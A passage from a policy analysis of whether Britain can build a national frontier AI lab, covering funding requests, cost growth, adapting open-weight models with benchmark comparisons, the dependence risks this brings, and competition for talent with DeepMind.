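In September 2026, executives from BT, Leonardo, HPE and other companies asked Burnham for more than £20 billion over five years. The money would cover computing, data centres, energy and government purchases of AI (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). The executives also wanted a capability plan within 90 days and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support. They warned that Britain risks losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*).

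Cosine coordinated the letter, and HPE built Isambard-AI. Several signatories would expect to win some of the contracts, which may explain why the list is so broad, though it doesn't make them wrong. £20 billion would pay for the smaller lab two and a half times over, or for about a third of the larger one, but it might not produce either if it is spread over data centres, energy projects and procurement.

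According to the University of Surrey's summary of their view, Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on the basic security of critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than one spent on training an advanced model. That is probably right for cyber defence, since most attackers still get in through unpatched software and default passwords. But it doesn't apply to the scientific or economic reasons for wanting a national lab.

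#### How long it would take

Securing power may take longer than securing money. To avoid a wait like Nscale's at Loughton, a national lab would have to go somewhere that already has power, such as the site of an old power station or steelworks. If ministers approved the smaller lab in early 2027, found such a site and hired quickly, a first full-sized model in 2029 would be a good result, although the leading models would have advanced further by then.

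Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of the leading edge at two to three and a half times a year. If costs start at *C* and grow by a factor *g* each year, the total over *n* years is:

total = *C* × (*g*^*n* − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1)

The larger lab would cost an average of £12.6 billion a year. If that were only the first year's cost, and costs doubled annually, the five-year total would be about £390 billion. If costs instead grew three and a half times each year, the total would be £2.6 trillion, nearly as much as Britain produces in a year. Neither Britain nor Alphabet could afford that. Cost growth therefore has to slow eventually, and a country that wants to catch up would do better to spend heavily after it slows than before.

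### Starting from somebody else's model

A British lab could avoid much of this cost by improving an existing open-weight model. Cognition, an American company that makes coding tools, did this by applying more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, as *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes. On Cognition's own FrontierCode test, in which the maintainers of open-source projects set the standard for acceptable code, the new model scored within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and cost 64% less to run.

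Harder tests show a much larger gap. The scores below come from that post and from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026):

| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 54.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | not listed | 23.9% | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Cognition wrote both versions of FrontierCode and had no reason to make its own model look bad, so the drop is believable. Extra training added about six points to Kimi K3's score on two quite different tests. That nearly closed the gap on the easier one, but on Terminal-Bench 4 SWE-2 still scored less than half as much as the leader.

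Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though, scored only 26.3% on FrontierCode 2.0. On that one benchmark, a company that had started from Chinese weights was within three points of Google DeepMind. Gemini is surely better at many other things, but the gap between an adapted open model and a frontier one can be small for a specialised product.

Isambard-AI could do this kind of work. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with one for running the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so training it would need about 45 terabytes, or roughly a tenth of the machine, plus some more for working data. Imperial College London and Thomson Reuters similarly built a model called Thomson by further training an open model on the company's own legal and professional data, and they say the model kept its general abilities.

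Britain would then depend on the Chinese companies that publish the weights, and Moonshot or Beijing could decide not to publish the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski find open weights both more capable and "more politically exposed" than people usually assume. If that happened, a British lab with enough chips to train from scratch, even at a modest scale, could carry on from the last model it had, but a lab that had only adapted other people's models could not.

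### Whether the gap is widening

AI may now be speeding up its leading developers' work enough to widen their lead over everyone else. If the leaders' own models let them make two years' worth of ordinary progress each year, while a British lab with weaker tools makes a year and a half's worth, then after two years the leaders will have advanced by four years and the British lab by three. The lab would be a further year behind even if it had made no mistakes.

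Buying access to the leading models would only partly help a British lab. Developers may use their best models internally for months before anyone else gets them, and American developers' terms generally forbid customers from using a model to build a competitor. The lab might have to do its research with open models.

The record so far doesn't clearly show a widening gap. On the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, open-weight models were closer to the leaders in mid-2026 than in 2025, even though the American companies had greatly increased their spending. Followers learn from published research, staff who change jobs and the leaders' outputs. But those followers are Chinese companies with far more chips than any British-owned one. Their success suggests that a lab can stay within a year of the frontier without matching the leaders' spending, but not that it could do so with Isambard-AI.

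### Whether DeepMind trains rivals or outbids them

Four of the six "cofounders" who joined Silver at Ineffable in September had worked at DeepMind, and three of them had worked with him to build AlphaStar, the system that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. It is hard to assemble a team that has already worked together in a country without a large lab. Most investors also would not offer a billion dollars for an untried method unless the founder had DeepMind on their CV.

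DeepMind is more of a problem for smaller employers. All the money Cosine has raised would pay about 14 people for one year at DeepMind's 2020 cost per head. Some engineers will accept lower pay to work on something they care about, but a company can't staff a whole lab with them.

DeepMind can also delay staff who leave for competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its British staff had non-compete clauses lasting up to a year, a long time in this field, and that the company paid them during that period. California doesn't enforce such clauses, so a Google researcher in Mountain View can join a competitor immediately. Limiting non-competes for AI researchers would cost the Treasury almost nothing and might help British-owned labs more than another £60 million in the fund, though it would give Google another reason to put new jobs in California.

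DeepMind has probably added more skilled people to the British market than it has kept from British firms. Many of its researchers came from abroad to join it, and without it they would more likely be in San Francisco than at Cosine. The benefit goes mostly to well-known founders, who raise most of their money from Americans. Germany's BioNTech bought InstaDeep, the London company where another of the new cofounders led research, in 2023, so Google isn't the only foreign buyer Britain has to worry about.

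### Results that would count

Lumen Sovereign could provide the earliest evidence, but Cosine would need to name the model it started from and let outsiders test the new model on tasks it hadn't seen. A score well above SWE-2's 24% on FrontierCode 2.0 would show that a small British company can adapt a model as well as a rich American one. Missing the deadline by a few months would matter much less than a weak score.

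To show that Britain can build near the frontier, a company under British control would have to train a general model from scratch, on chips it could keep using in a dispute. The AI Security Institute could test the model on the same scale as the leading ones. A model within about six months of the best closed model would be near the frontier by any reasonable standard, and one within a year would still be impressive. The company would have to repeat this the following year, because one good model might only mean that someone had paid for one expensive training run.

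Ineffable needs a different test because it may never make a general model of the usual kind. It would be persuasive if its system learned, without human examples, to do a useful non-game task that neither Claude nor Gemini could do. Estimates of what a national lab would need would then have to be revised, because they are all based on the assumption that Britain has to follow the American method.
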